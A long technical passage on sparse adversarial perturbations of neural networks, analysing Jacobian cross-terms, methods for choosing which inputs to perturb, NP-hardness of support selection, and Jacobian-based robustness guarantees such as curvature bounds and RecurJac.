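A root-sum-square also appears in work on margins, but there it comes from measuring the perturbation by its Euclidean length and implies nothing about cancellation between inputs. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) estimates an input's distance to the boundary between two classes by dividing the difference between the two scores by the Euclidean length of the difference between their gradients. That length is the root-sum-square of that difference's entries. With a margin gradient of (0.5, −2, 1, 0.1), a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 0.23 in the linear model. Moving each of the four inputs by 0.1 can lower it by 0.36.

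### How small cosines add up

Nearly orthogonal columns can still produce an error well above the root-sum-square, because the number of pairs grows roughly as k². In the earlier example, ten columns of equal length have a cosine of 0.05 between every pair. If the adversary moves all ten inputs in the same direction, the 45 cross-terms raise the squared error by 45%. The error rises by about 20%, from 3.16 to 3.81 column lengths.

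No other arrangement with cosines of at most 0.05 gives a larger increase. *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011), a paper on recovering sparse signals, has a lemma that covers this case. If no cosine exceeds μ in absolute value, the squared length of a combination of k columns is at most 1 + (k − 1)μ times what it would be if they were orthogonal. Applied to the Jacobian, this gives

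‖Jδ‖ ≤ ε √(1 + (k − 1)μ) √(s₁² + … + s_k²)

The columns need not have equal norms. At μ = 0.05, this upper bound is 5% above the root-sum-square for three inputs and 20% above it for ten. For the bound to hold for every possible support, μ must be the largest cosine between any two columns, not an average.

The signs of the cosines also matter. Suppose all 45 are −0.05. A pair of inputs then reinforces each other when the two move in opposite directions, but with more than two inputs, not every pair can do this. The adversary does best by moving five inputs up and five down, so that 25 pairs reinforce each other and 20 partly cancel. The squared error then rises by only 5%.

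Columns can look nearly orthogonal by a general measure even when the worst-case error is noticeably higher than it would be for orthogonal columns. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, use the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns. For given column lengths, this volume is largest when the columns are orthogonal. For ten columns with cosines of 0.05 between them, the volume is only about 4% below that maximum, but the error can be 20% higher than for orthogonal columns.

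### Do many outputs make columns orthogonal?

Roy and colleagues argue that cross-terms are small in their networks because the networks have far more outputs than inputs. They report a mean pairwise cosine below 0.05.

The argument works for random vectors. Two independent random directions in m dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√m, which is 0.008 for 15,908 outputs. 102 such columns form 5,151 pairs, and the largest of their cosines would be about 0.03. With ten of these columns, the adversary could exceed the root-sum-square by at most around 3%.

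Ghosh and colleagues prove that the columns of a Jacobian are nearly orthogonal, with a probability that rises with the number of outputs, if each column is drawn independently from a distribution that has no preferred direction in output space. A network that predicts a flow is unlikely to satisfy that assumption. Neighbouring patches of a heated wall act on nearly the same part of the fluid, so an accurate network should respond to them in nearly the same way.

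When the coordinates of random vectors are correlated, the cosines between the vectors depend on an intrinsic dimension, p_int, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. *How high is 'high'?* (2025) shows that the largest cosines among n such vectors are of order √(log n / p_int). For 102 vectors, ignoring constants, this is 0.017 when p_int is 15,908 and 0.48 when it is 20. POD-DeepONet, one of Roy and colleagues' networks, assembles each output field from 32 fixed patterns, so its 102 columns for the pressure field alone all lie in a 32-dimensional space. If none of these columns is zero, their root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.15 by the p²/m bound, however fine the mesh.

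Cross-terms between neighbouring inputs can be large even when the average cosine between columns is small. Suppose 100 evenly spaced inputs each raise a bell-shaped bump in the output, centred on the input's own position, with a standard deviation of 1.5 spacings. The cosine between the columns of two inputs n positions apart is e^(−n²/9), regardless of the number of mesh points, if the mesh is fine enough to resolve the bumps. The cosine is 0.89 for neighbours and 0.64 for inputs two positions apart, but most pairs are much further apart, so the mean over all pairs is only 0.043. An adversary who changed three neighbouring inputs would get an error of 2.80 column lengths, which is 62% above the root-sum-square of 1.73 and close to the top-k sum of 3.

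So a mean below 0.05 over all pairs gives very little information about the top k, because ten of 102 inputs form less than 1% of the pairs. The mean would stay below 0.05 even if 23 of the columns were parallel and all the other pairs were orthogonal. If the average keeps the signs of the cosines, it is even less informative. With half the columns pointing in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the mean is −0.01, yet the adversary can reach the full top-k sum.

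The most sensitive inputs may also be unusually alike. In S-DeepONet, another of the four networks, they are the inlet velocity and the last three values of the heat-flux profile, which a recurrent encoder reads in sequence. We would most expect large cosines among those three neighbouring values, but they contribute only three of the 5,151 pairs. In POD-DeepONet, the 100 heat-flux inputs have column norms of around 10⁻¹², so 96% of the pairs involve only inputs with no practical effect. Cross-terms hardly matter in that network anyway, because its d_eff of 1.02 implies that the second-longest column is about 1% as long as the longest.

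The 30 random projections that Roy and colleagues used for the column norms could also estimate the cosines, but each estimate would have a sampling error of about 0.18. Even for exactly orthogonal columns, the estimates would average about 0.15 in absolute value. Computing the top ten columns exactly would take ten forward passes and give the exact cosines for that support.

### When inputs interact

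Suppose we move input i by a and input j by b. Their interaction is the change in the output when both move, minus the changes when each moves alone. For a smooth function, this equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle that the two moves span. If the norm of the mixed derivative is at most B on that rectangle, the norm of the interaction is at most B|ab|.

In the function ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ from the first worked example, the inputs interact only through the product x₁x₂. Changing x₁ by a and x₂ by b gives an interaction of exactly ab. Raising both inputs by 0.1 gives an interaction of 0.01, while lowering x₁ from 2 to 0.1 and x₂ from 5 to 0 gives 9.5. Separately, these two decreases lower the output by 12.5 and 11.0, but together they lower it by only 14.0.

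Interaction vanishes for every pair of inputs if the function is additive, that is, a sum of functions of one input each. Those functions can be strongly curved, so an additive function can still have a large remainder. Image classifiers seem to be nearly additive in places, since *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the effects of adding one pixel and dropping another nearly add up even where the gradient predicts them badly.

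*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy of such conditions for groups of inputs. At the lowest level, two groups affect separate outputs. One level up, they may affect the same output, but neither changes how that output depends on the other, so the mixed second derivatives between them are zero. S-DeepONet meets this weaker condition. One subnetwork encodes the inlet velocity and temperature, and another encodes the heat-flux profile. The network adds the two codes, and each output is a weighted sum of the result plus a constant. Changing the inlet velocity and a heat-flux value together therefore has exactly the sum of their separate effects, however large the changes. The Jacobian columns for these two inputs can still have a large cross-term. In the other three networks, nonlinear layers follow the step that merges the two groups, so the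 groups can interact.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active. If a perturbation stays inside one region, the inputs do not interact and the first-order approximation is exact. The second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so methods based on them fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks, as *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes.

The interaction comes from the kinks between regions. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has zero first and second derivatives at (0, 0). From there, raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 1 raises it to 1, so the entire effect is interaction.

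One remedy is to smooth the kinks before differentiating. *Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, ln(1 + e^(βt))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β increases. *SmoothHess* (2023) blurs the whole network with Gaussian noise and takes the second derivatives of the blurred version. More smoothing can make the second derivative at the starting point a better guide to the interaction, but it also changes the function more. For the single unit with β = 10, the interaction between the two moves is 0.86, fairly close to the true value of 1, but the mixed second derivative at the starting point is only about 0.0005, because nearly all the curvature lies in a narrow band around x₁ + x₂ = 1. With β = 1, the derivative at the starting point is 0.20, reasonably close to the smoothed function's interaction of 0.24, but the smoothed function no longer behaves much like the original unit.

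## Choosing which inputs to change

An attack on k inputs has to choose which inputs to change, called the support, and a new value for each. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every pixel-sparse attack as a local search over both choices. The attack keeps a current support and its values, proposes a change, and uses some rule to decide whether to accept it. A single sort finds the best choice for a linear model with one output or orthogonal columns, but in other cases practical methods usually only approximate it.

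### Ranking by column norm

The simplest method multiplies each column norm by the change allowed in the corresponding input, then keeps the k inputs with the largest products. Balda and colleagues show that this is exact for k = 1.

Multiplying each column norm by the largest allowed change in its input matters because the norm depends on the input's units. Suppose a model's output changes by 10 for each metre per second of inlet velocity and by 0.5 for each kelvin of inlet temperature. Velocity ranks first by raw norm. But Roy and colleagues let the velocity range only from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s, and the temperature from 275.4 to 309.4 K. From the middle of these ranges, an adversary can change the velocity by 0.26 m/s and the temperature by 17 K. The resulting products are 2.6 for velocity and 8.5 for temperature, so temperature ranks first.

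Standardizing the inputs removes their units, but the allowed change can still differ between inputs. Under Roy and colleagues' rule, an input at its mean can move by up to 1 standard deviation, and an input 0.9 standard deviations above its mean can move by up to 1.9. From here on, we assume the Jacobian columns already include these weights, so every input has the same budget ε.

Attacks on colour images need a score for whole pixels. Balda and colleagues treat each pixel's channels as a group, choose signs within each group, and compare the resulting errors across all groups. With four sign patterns for each of its 1,024 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image needs 4,096 evaluations of a short sum.

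In the earlier three-column example, with columns (3, 0), (0, 2.9) and (2.8, 0) and ε = 0.1, this ranking selects inputs 1 and 2, which together change the output by 0.417 to first order. It misses inputs 1 and 3, whose columns point in the same direction and which together change the output by 0.58.

### How much ranking can lose

Under a linear model, ranking by norm always finds a support that allows at least 1/√k of the best possible error. Let T be the set of the k inputs with the largest norms. Then, with the sums running over T,

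best error ≤ ε Σ s_i ≤ √k · ε √(Σ s_i²) ≤ √k · (best error on T)

The three steps use, in order, the top-k sum bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the root-sum-square bound. The greedy sign rule also reaches the root-sum-square, so the guarantee still holds if we use it instead of searching for the best signs on T. If every input can move in only one direction, the factor becomes 2√k.

The factor of √k cannot be improved for this method. Suppose k columns are orthogonal with length 1.001, and another k columns are identical with length 1. Ranking picks the orthogonal columns and gets an error of about √k ε, while the identical columns would give kε. The three-column example, where k = 2, is close to this worst case. The largest error there, 0.58, is 1.39 times the 0.417 that ranking finds, and √2 is about 1.41. When ten inputs are changed, ranking could find as little as 32% of the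 largest possible error.

The loss in a particular case is often smaller, and we can bound it without knowing the best support. Dividing the error found by the top-k sum bound gives 0.417/0.59 in the example, so the chosen pair achieves at least 71% of the best error. (The true figure is 72%.)

### Scores for classifiers

To lower a classifier's margin, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* scores each pixel by multiplying the size of each channel's gradient entry by the distance the channel can move in the direction that lowers the margin, then adding the results across channels. If a channel at 0.9 has a gradient entry of −2, raising it lowers the margin, but it can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, for a predicted drop of 0.2. A channel at 0.2 with an entry of −0.5 can rise by 0.8, for a predicted drop of 0.4, so it is the better choice even though its gradient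 is a quarter as large.

The saliency map of Papernot and colleagues uses a different score. Their attack aims for a chosen wrong class t. For input i, let α_i be the derivative of the output for class t, and β_i the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score for raising the input is

S_i = α_i |β_i| if α_i ≥ 0 and β_i ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

So an input scores well if raising it increases the target class's output and decreases the sum of the other classes' outputs. When choosing inputs to lower, the attack reverses both sign conditions and uses the score |α_i| β_i. It changes the chosen pixels by a fixed step, usually to black or white, and removes pixels from the search once they reach either limit.

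If the outputs are probabilities, they sum to 1, so β_i = −α_i and the score is α_i². The map then ranks pixels by the gradient of the target's probability. β_i adds information only if the outputs are logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot and colleagues used logits in their main attack and probabilities in a later version.

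Wiyatno and Xu (2018) explain in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* that the attack scores pixels in pairs, adding the two α's and the two β's, because single pixels often fail the sign conditions. For example, a pixel with α = 3 and β = 1 scores zero, and so does one with α = −0.5 and β = −4, but together they have α = 2.5 and β = −3, for a score of 7.5. With probabilities, pairing would add nothing, because the best pair would be the two best single pixels.

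Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation. A 28 × 28 image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and a 224 × 224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs of coordinates. Modas and colleagues left this attack out of their ImageNet tests because of the computation it required.

The score also has a flaw when it is computed from logits, because β_i gives every non-target class the same weight, including classes with no chance of being predicted. Suppose one pixel raises the target's logit by 1, leaves the current class's logit unchanged, and lowers the other logits by 5 in total. Its score is 5, but it closes the gap between the target and the current class by only 1. A second pixel that raises the target's logit by 1, lowers the current class's by 2, and has no net effect on the rest would score only 2, even though it closes the gap by 3. The gradient of the target's probability avoids this problem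 because it weights each class by its current probability.

Wiyatno and Xu's results fit this explanation. On a network for handwritten digits, the attack that only raises pixels changed an average of 17.9 pixels when it used probabilities and 52.0 when it used logits. They also tested a variant that, at each step, considers every class and both raising and lowering pixels. With probabilities, this variant needed 14.1 changes on digits, but on two other datasets it needed slightly more than the attack that only raises pixels.

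Probabilities have a weakness too, because their gradients almost vanish when a network is very confident. Defensive distillation is a training method that produces this effect by making networks extremely confident. Against digit networks trained this way, each attack based on probabilities succeeded on 0.1% of images, while each attack based on logits succeeded on at least 98.7%. A ranking of inputs can therefore fail because the chosen output has almost no gradient, even if the network is easy to fool.

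### Linearising the decision boundary

SparseFool, the attack of Modas and colleagues, takes its gradient at the boundary between two classes instead of at the original image. It first runs DeepFool, which looks for the nearest image with a different label in Euclidean distance. It then treats the boundary near that image as flat. The boundary's normal vector w is the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score, both taken at the nearby image.

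The attack next moves the input with the largest |w_i| just far enough to reach the flat boundary. If the input reaches the end of its allowed range first, the attack leaves it there and moves the input with the next-largest |w_i|. Real boundaries curve, so the label may not have changed when the attack reaches the flat estimate. In that case, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new image. It can also aim beyond the estimate, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

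In Modas and colleagues' tests, the saliency-map attack changed 2.9 times as many pixels as SparseFool on handwritten digits and took 4.7 times as long. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.4 times as many and took 15.5 times as long.

Even for a flat boundary, the order in which SparseFool changes inputs minimises the total change rather than the number of inputs changed. Suppose the score gap to close is 0.3. Input A has |w| = 2 and can move by 0.1, and input B has |w| = 1 and can move by 0.5. SparseFool moves A by 0.1, which closes 0.2 of the gap, and then moves B by 0.1. Moving B alone by 0.3 would have been enough. To change the fewest inputs, we should rank them by |w_i| times the available range, because the k inputs with the largest products can close at least as much of the gap as any other k inputs.

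### Adding inputs one at a time

For a model with many outputs, adding inputs one by one lets us take cross-terms into account. Let t be the sum of the columns chosen so far, each with its sign. Adding input j with the better of its two signs increases ‖t‖² by

s_j² + 2 |t·c_j|

In the three-column example, we start with input 1. Adding input 2 would increase the squared length by 8.41 and adding input 3 by 24.64, so we add input 3 and find the best pair.

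The inner products t·c_j are the entries of Jᵀt, so one reverse-mode pass gives all of them. A forward-mode pass then gives the chosen column. Once we have the column norms, choosing ten inputs takes about 20 passes.

This method has the same √k guarantee as ranking. Before the i-th choice, we have used only i − 1 inputs, so at least one of the i most sensitive inputs is still available. Adding it would increase the squared length by at least s_i², and the method's choice increases it by at least as much. After k steps, the error is therefore at least the top-k root-sum-square.

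Greedy addition can still choose a poor first input. With columns (1.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) and k = 2, it takes the longest column first and ends with an error of 1.49ε, while the two identical columns would give 2ε. Trying each input as the starting point fixes this example. Another remedy is to keep swapping a chosen input for an unchosen one as long as the error rises. With three of 102 inputs chosen, there are only 297 possible swaps at each step.

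In a real network, every change alters the Jacobian, so an order computed at the original input can become outdated. Papernot and colleagues recompute the derivatives after changing each pair of inputs. GreedyPixel, an attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for comparison, fixes its order at the original image.

Some attacks instead start with a dense perturbation and remove inputs from it. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) start from a gradient attack and optimise the perturbation to fool the network while changing as few coordinates as possible. In one example, the dense attack changed 150,523 coordinates and their attack changed four.

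### Sparse singular vectors

If we limited only the Euclidean length of δ, the worst perturbation would be a multiple of the leading right singular vector of J. If we also allow at most k non-zero entries, finding the worst perturbation becomes a sparse principal component problem for JᵀJ. The non-zero entries of the solution suggest which inputs to change, and we can then move each of those inputs by the full ±ε.

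One shortcut is to compute the ordinary leading singular vector and keep its k largest entries. In the three-column example, the vector is about (0.73, 0, 0.68), which correctly picks inputs 1 and 3. But the shortcut fails when many weak inputs push the output in the same direction. Suppose 100 columns of length 0.2 all point the same way, and one column of length 1.5 is orthogonal to them. The weak columns have a joint singular value of 2, so they determine the leading vector. Changing the three inputs with the largest entries then gives an error of only 0.6ε, while changing the strong input alone would give 1.5ε.

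A better method alternates between choosing inputs and choosing a direction u in output space. With u fixed, we treat the model as having a single output, the component along u, so the best k inputs to change are those with the largest |u·c_i|. We choose those inputs and their signs, set u to the direction of the resulting output change, and repeat. Each round takes one reverse-mode and one forward-mode pass, and the error never falls between rounds.

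The method can get stuck, so it should be run from several starting directions. It finds the aligned pair when it starts from the direction of column 1. But if it starts from the combined output change of inputs 1 and 2, the three scores are 2.157, 2.016 and 2.013, so it keeps inputs 1 and 2 and stays at 0.417.

### Which versions are NP-hard

Choosing the support is NP-hard for a linear model with many outputs, even if all columns of its Jacobian J have the same norm and the signs of the changes are obvious. We can show this by building J from a graph. J has one column for each node and one row for each edge, with ones in the columns of the edge's two endpoints and zeros elsewhere. If Δ is the largest number of edges at any node, we then add rows containing a single 1 until every column has exactly Δ ones.

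Every column now has length √Δ, and the cross-term of two columns is 1 if an edge joins their nodes and 0 otherwise. Since no cross-term is negative, the adversary should raise all the chosen inputs. The squared error is then at most ε²(kΔ + k(k − 1)), with equality only if every pair of chosen nodes is joined. Finding the best support would therefore tell us whether the graph contains k nodes that are all joined to each other, which is the NP-hard clique problem.

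The same matrix can be used to show that the sparse principal component problem is NP-hard, because the largest eigenvalue of a k × k block of JᵀJ is at most Δ + k − 1, again with equality only for a clique.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One input, any number of outputs | Find the longest column |
| k inputs, one linear output | Sort |
| k inputs, orthogonal columns | Sort |
| Fewest inputs needed to cross one flat boundary | Sort |
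| k inputs, many linear outputs | NP-hard |
| Signs for all inputs, many linear outputs | NP-hard |
| Fewest pixels that fool a real network | NP-hard |

These hardness results apply when k can grow with the size of the problem. Changing three of 102 inputs allows only about 690,000 combinations of support and signs. A computer can check them all quickly once it has the table of inner products, so there is no need to approximate the linear optimum for networks like those of Roy and colleagues at k = 3. For ten inputs, there are about 10¹⁶ combinations.

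### Searching without gradients

One-pixel attacks use differential evolution, in which each candidate is a list of k positions and their new values. The search runs the network on every candidate and keeps those that do more damage. Sparse-RS, a random search method for attacking images, keeps only one candidate. At each step it swaps some of the chosen pixels for other random ones, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the change only if it improves the loss.

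These searches measure the true output, so they account for the remainder and all interactions. They also work when the attacker can query a network but cannot access its derivatives. However, they evaluate only one candidate at a time, whereas a single reverse-mode pass scores every input.

Checking the true loss greatly reduces the number of steps an attack needs when the gradient is useless. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates the effect for a simple additive model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack succeeds once 10 of the 20 pixels it changes are helpful. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every proposal succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that tries random swaps and keeps only those that improve the margin needs about 300 steps on average.

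The attack developed in the same paper combines the two approaches. It draws pixels at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the pixel's gradient score in standard deviations above the mean. Raising the temperature T makes the choice more uniform. A pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 4. The attack uses T = 4 for adding pixels and T = 1 for removing them. It sets each new pixel's colour from the signs of the gradient and accepts the swap only if the true loss improves. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixel again, so that it doesn't keep retrying a few pixels with misleadingly high scores.

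### The effective perturbation dimension

How much an adversary gains from choosing inputs carefully depends on how unevenly the inputs share the model's sensitivity. The effective perturbation dimension, which already appeared in the comparison of the two bounds, measures this:

d_eff = (s₁ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + … + s_d²)

If q inputs have equal norms and all the others have zero, d_eff is q.

Roy and colleagues' bound on the effect of the best single input has a short proof. No norm exceeds s₁, so Σ s_i² ≤ s₁ Σ s_i. Dividing both sides by Σ s_i and by √(Σ s_i²) gives

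s₁ / √(Σ s_i²) ≥ √(Σ s_i²) / Σ s_i = 1/√d_eff

Changing the best single input therefore causes an error of at least 1/√d_eff times the root-sum-square error over all the inputs. Equality holds when all the non-zero norms are equal. Orthogonality matters only if we interpret the root-sum-square as the damage from a dense attack.

For 102 inputs:

| Column norms | d_eff | Guaranteed share, 1/√d_eff | Actual share of the best input |
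|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All equal | 102 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| One of 10, the rest 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The last row shows how loose the bound can be. The 101 weak inputs contribute about half of the sum of the norms but only 1% of the sum of the squared norms. So d_eff is 4, even though one input accounts for nearly all of the root-sum-square.

Roy and colleagues point out that k inputs do not always achieve at least √(k/d_eff) of the root-sum-square. For example, column norms of 10, 2 and 2 give a d_eff of 1.8, so the formula would assign two inputs more than 100% of the root-sum-square. Their corrected bound multiplies 1/√d_eff by √(1 + (k − 1)(s_k/s₁)²). Here it guarantees 76%, while the actual share is 98%. Anyone who has the column norms can compute the actual share, so d_eff is more useful as a summary than as a bound.

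How to interpret a given d_eff also depends on the number of inputs, d. The Hoyer measure adjusts for this. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) applies it to perturbations. Applied to column norms, it equals (√d − √d_eff)/(√d − 1), which is 0 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. A d_eff of 30 gives 0.51 for 102 inputs and 0.92 for 3,072.

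Neither measure accounts for the angles between columns. In the three-column example, d_eff is 3.0, and it would still be 3.0 if the columns were all orthogonal or all parallel. However, the best two-input error would be 0.417 with orthogonal columns and 0.59 with parallel ones.

Units affect d_eff too. For the velocity and temperature sensitivities of 10 and 0.5, d_eff is 1.10. Measuring velocity in centimetres per second changes it to 1.38. Weighting both inputs by their allowed changes gives 1.56, which is the only one of the three values that describes what the adversary can do.

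### Magnitude times concentration

Multiplying every column by 1,000 would make a model far more fragile but leave d_eff unchanged. Roy and colleagues therefore split the relative output error of the best k-sparse attack into two factors:

relative error = M · ρ(k)

M = ε √(Σ s_i²) / ‖f(x)‖

ρ(k) = √(s₁² + … + s_k²) / √(Σ s_i²)

M is the magnitude, and ρ(k) is the share of the root-sum-square that belongs to the k most sensitive inputs. Their product is the top-k root-sum-square bound divided by the length of the output.

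Their proof of the equality assumes orthogonal columns. In general, the two bounds from the linear model give

M · ρ(k) ≤ best relative error ≤ √k · M · ρ(k)

This matters when we use the formula to classify networks as vulnerable or safe. Suppose the adversary may change three inputs, and an error of 30% counts as a failure. Under the linear model, a successful attack exists if M · ρ(3) is above 0.30, and none exists if it is below 0.173. Between those values, whether an attack exists depends on the cross-terms.

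M, the root-sum-square of the column norms, is also easy to confuse with their mean, the average sensitivity. M equals the mean multiplied by d/√d_eff, so two networks with the same mean can have very different values of M. Roy and colleagues list the same four numbers as mean column norms in one place and as root-sum-squares in another, but they can't be both. If they are means, they differ nearly eightfold between the networks, but the corresponding values of M differ by a factor of only about 1.4. Differences in M would then explain much less of the networks' differing vulnerability than Roy and colleagues suggest.

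## Turning the estimate into a guarantee

The bounds so far describe the linear model, which uses derivatives taken at a single input. These derivatives don't limit how the classifier behaves a finite distance away. Suppose a classifier's margin depends on one input x as 1.5 − 100 max(0, x − 0.01). At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the linear model predicts that changing x has no effect. But raising x to 0.05 lowers the margin to −2.5.

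A guarantee therefore needs information about the network between the original input and the altered one. If we move from x to x + δ in a straight line, the total change in the output is exactly

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) δ dt

The linear model uses J(x) in place of J(x + tδ) along the whole path. To get a guarantee, we can bound how fast J changes, bound how large its columns become, or replace J with linear functions that provably stay below or above the network.

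### Bounding the curvature

Take a classifier's margin m, with gradient g at x. Suppose that between any two allowed inputs the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. L is then a *Lipschitz constant* of the gradient. Subtracting the linear prediction g·δ from the formula above leaves the remainder:

m(x + δ) − m(x) − g·δ = ∫₀¹ (∇m(x + tδ) − g)·δ dt

By time t the path has covered a distance of t‖δ‖, so the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖δ‖. The integrand is then at most Lt‖δ‖² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½. This gives

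|remainder| ≤ L‖δ‖²/2

The bound is exact for x₂², the second output in the first worked example, where L = 2. The same proof works for a network with many outputs, with J in place of the gradient.

A k-sparse change has a squared length of at most kε², so its remainder is at most Lkε²/2. Adding this to the top-k sum limits how far the real margin can fall. Suppose the adversary can change five inputs, the five largest gradient entries are all 0.2 in absolute value, and L = 0.5:

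| ε | Largest drop in the linear model | Largest remainder | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

If the margin is 1.5, this guarantees that the label won't change for any ε up to about 0.77. At ε = 1, the linear model predicts that the margin will drop by 1.0, which would leave the label unchanged. But the true result could be anything from a drop of 2.25 to a rise of 0.25, so the attack could change the label or even increase the margin.

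The earlier bound of λC/2 for a single pixel, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, is a special case in which λ is L for that pixel's channels alone and ‖δ‖² is at most C, because no channel can change by more than 1. When an attack adds pixels one at a time, adding a pixel is certain to lower the margin if the predicted drop exceeds λC/2. The attack is certain to rank two pixels correctly if their predicted drops differ by more than the sum of their remainder bounds. For colour pixels with λ = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.75 and 1.5, which are high compared with typical margins, such as the 1.5 in our example.

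The constant L needs to cover only sparse changes, which can make it much smaller. Suppose every second derivative of the margin, including the mixed ones, equals h. For changes to all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, L is then 3,072h. For changes to five inputs, only a 5 × 5 block of second derivatives matters, and L is 5h. Using 3,072h for five-input changes would make the remainder bound about 600 times larger than necessary.

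### Why the bound suits ReLU networks badly

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink. Two inputs on either side of the kink can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Within one linear region, the gradient is constant and L is zero. The curvature bound is therefore exact if the allowed changes stay within one region, but gives no guarantee if they cross a kink.

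*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a locally Lipschitz input gradient to show that the remainder grows as the square of the perturbation's length. It justifies the assumption by noting that ReLU and other common activation functions are Lipschitz continuous, but a function's Lipschitz continuity doesn't limit how fast its gradient changes. The assumption holds for a ReLU network in a small enough neighbourhood of an input that isn't on a kink, but that neighbourhood may be smaller than the perturbation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes the narrower claim that ReLU networks satisfy the assumption only piecewise.

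Crossing a kink also changes how the remainder grows. If a unit's kink lies 0.01 away, moving a total distance ε toward and past it gives a remainder of ε − 0.01, which is roughly proportional to ε instead of ε². Shrinking the budget from 1 to 0.1 reduces this remainder about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold for a smooth function.

Smoothing the network makes L finite, but the resulting bound can still be too loose to be useful. The second derivative of SoftPlus, the smooth version of a ReLU, is at most β/4, and SoftPlus differs from the ReLU by at most ln 2/β. At β = 100 the two functions agree to within 0.007, but L is 25, so the remainder bound for a move of length 1 is 12.5. The true remainder can't exceed 1, because the slope stays between 0 and 1. Bounding the slopes directly makes more sense for networks like these.

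### Bounding the Jacobian over a region

Let S_i be a number that the norm of column i never exceeds at any allowed input. Writing J(x + tδ)δ as a sum of columns, the exact formula for the output change gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σ |δ_i| ∫₀¹ ‖c_i(x + tδ)‖ dt ≤ Σ |δ_i| S_i ≤ ε × (sum of the k largest S_i)

This is the top-k sum bound with regional bounds in place of the column norms at x. It holds for the real network with no remainder term. The proof requires every point on the path to be an allowed input, which is always true here because scaling down a sparse change doesn't alter any new coordinates or exceed the budget. The proof also works for ReLU networks because their slope along a straight path jumps at only finitely many points.

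For a classifier, we apply this to the gap between the correct class's score and each rival's. Suppose the gap is 1.5, the adversary can change three inputs by up to 0.5 each, and the three largest regional bounds on the gap's derivatives sum to 1.9. The gap can then fall by at most 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, so the correct class still scores higher than this rival.

We can improve on this because the path starts at x. In its first half, no input has moved by more than 0.25, so a bound for that smaller region is enough. If the three largest bounds there sum to 1.1, the gap can fall by at most 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.75. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) proves the corresponding result for dense perturbations and divides the path into 30 intervals in its experiments.

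Knowing the sign of a derivative also helps. Suppose a pixel is black and the derivative of the gap with respect to it always lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The adversary can only brighten the pixel, which widens the gap, so the pixel adds nothing to the worst case. If we knew only that the derivative's absolute value was at most 0.5, we would have to assume that brightening the pixel could shrink the gap at a rate of up to 0.5.

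For networks with many outputs, orthogonal Jacobian columns could again reduce the top-k sum to a root-sum-square, but they would have to be orthogonal at every allowed input. Separate bounds on the Jacobian's entries rarely establish this, because they don't show whether the positive and negative terms in the dot product of two columns cancel.

### How RecurJac works

RecurJac computes an upper and a lower bound for every entry of the Jacobian over a region. It first uses an existing method to find a range for the input to each hidden unit. These ranges limit the units' slopes. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope 1, one whose input stays negative has slope 0, and one whose input may change sign can have either slope.

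In a network with one hidden layer, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over the hidden units. Each unit contributes the product of its input weight, its slope and its output weight. Suppose there are three units, all active at x, whose weight products are 2, −3 and 1, so the derivative at x is 0. If the third unit stays active throughout the region but the other two may switch off, the derivative can be as low as −2 or as high as 3. An input that appears harmless at x can therefore have a regional bound of 3.

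Deeper networks have many layers of such slopes. Multiplying the ranges layer by layer gives bounds that quickly become loose, because it treats quantities that depend on the same unit as if they could vary independently. RecurJac works back from the output and checks whether the sign of the output's derivative with respect to each unit is known. If it is, the signs of the weights determine the worst-case slope. RecurJac fixes that slope and merges the weight matrices on either side of the unit, which leaves a shallower network to bound by the same procedure. Where the derivative's sign is unknown, it uses the full range of slopes.

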